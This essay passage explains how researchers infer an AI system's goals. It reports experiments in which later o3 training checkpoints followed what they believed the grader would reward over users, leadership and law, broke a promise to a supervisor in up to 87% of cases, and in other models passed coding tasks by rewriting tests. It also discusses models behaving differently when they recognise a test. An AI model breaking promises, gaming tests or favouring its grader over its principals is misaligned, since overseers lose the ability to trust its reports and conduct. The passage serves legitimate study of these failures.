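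They then studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

The most striking experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

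| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. In one case, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and predicted that the grader would want the tests to pass. The checkpoint then broke its promise.

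The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so the experiment did not teach it to lie. The checkpoint mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership wanted the task finished. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, since the policy changed with the model's beliefs about what its actions would lead to.

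Models that had learned to cheat also shifted more toward the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by rewriting the tests. In one comparison, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the method failed. But flaws in the documents do not easily explain why the effect grew during training, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

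### Predicting conduct in new situations

A system's training history is a good guide to which possible goals we should try to tell apart. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so we should test whether the agent's goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level. In o3's training, the grader's approval determined the reward, so we should test whether the model has any goal besides that approval. But we can't tell from the history what we will find. Both systems learned from reward, yet the CoinRun agents ran past the coin that had earned it, while the late o3 checkpoint followed what it believed its grader would reward.

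Behavior shows more directly which goal a system has, but only in the situations we try. CoinRun agents always start at the left, so "go right" and "get away from the start" produce the same behavior. We could distinguish the two by starting an agent in the middle of a level or reversing the level. The right test is harder to find for a language model, because the model may recognize the test and behave differently. Behavior also does not show *why* a model seeks its grader's approval. It might pursue approval for its own sake, or to keep its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish these two cases, though the models might act very differently once no grader could affect them.

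Evidence from inside a network can help most when we can't test the network in the situation itself. If we knew that an agent's moves depended on the distance to the starting wall, we could predict its behavior in a reversed level without running one. Researchers can seldom analyze a network that completely, so they would still need to test such a prediction, as Wang and colleagues did with repeated names in GPT-2.

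If an accident produced an exact copy of the late o3 checkpoint, the copy would have no goals on a view like Butlin's, because nobody would have trained it. A company deciding whether to trust the copy's promises should still expect it to break them about as often as the original does.
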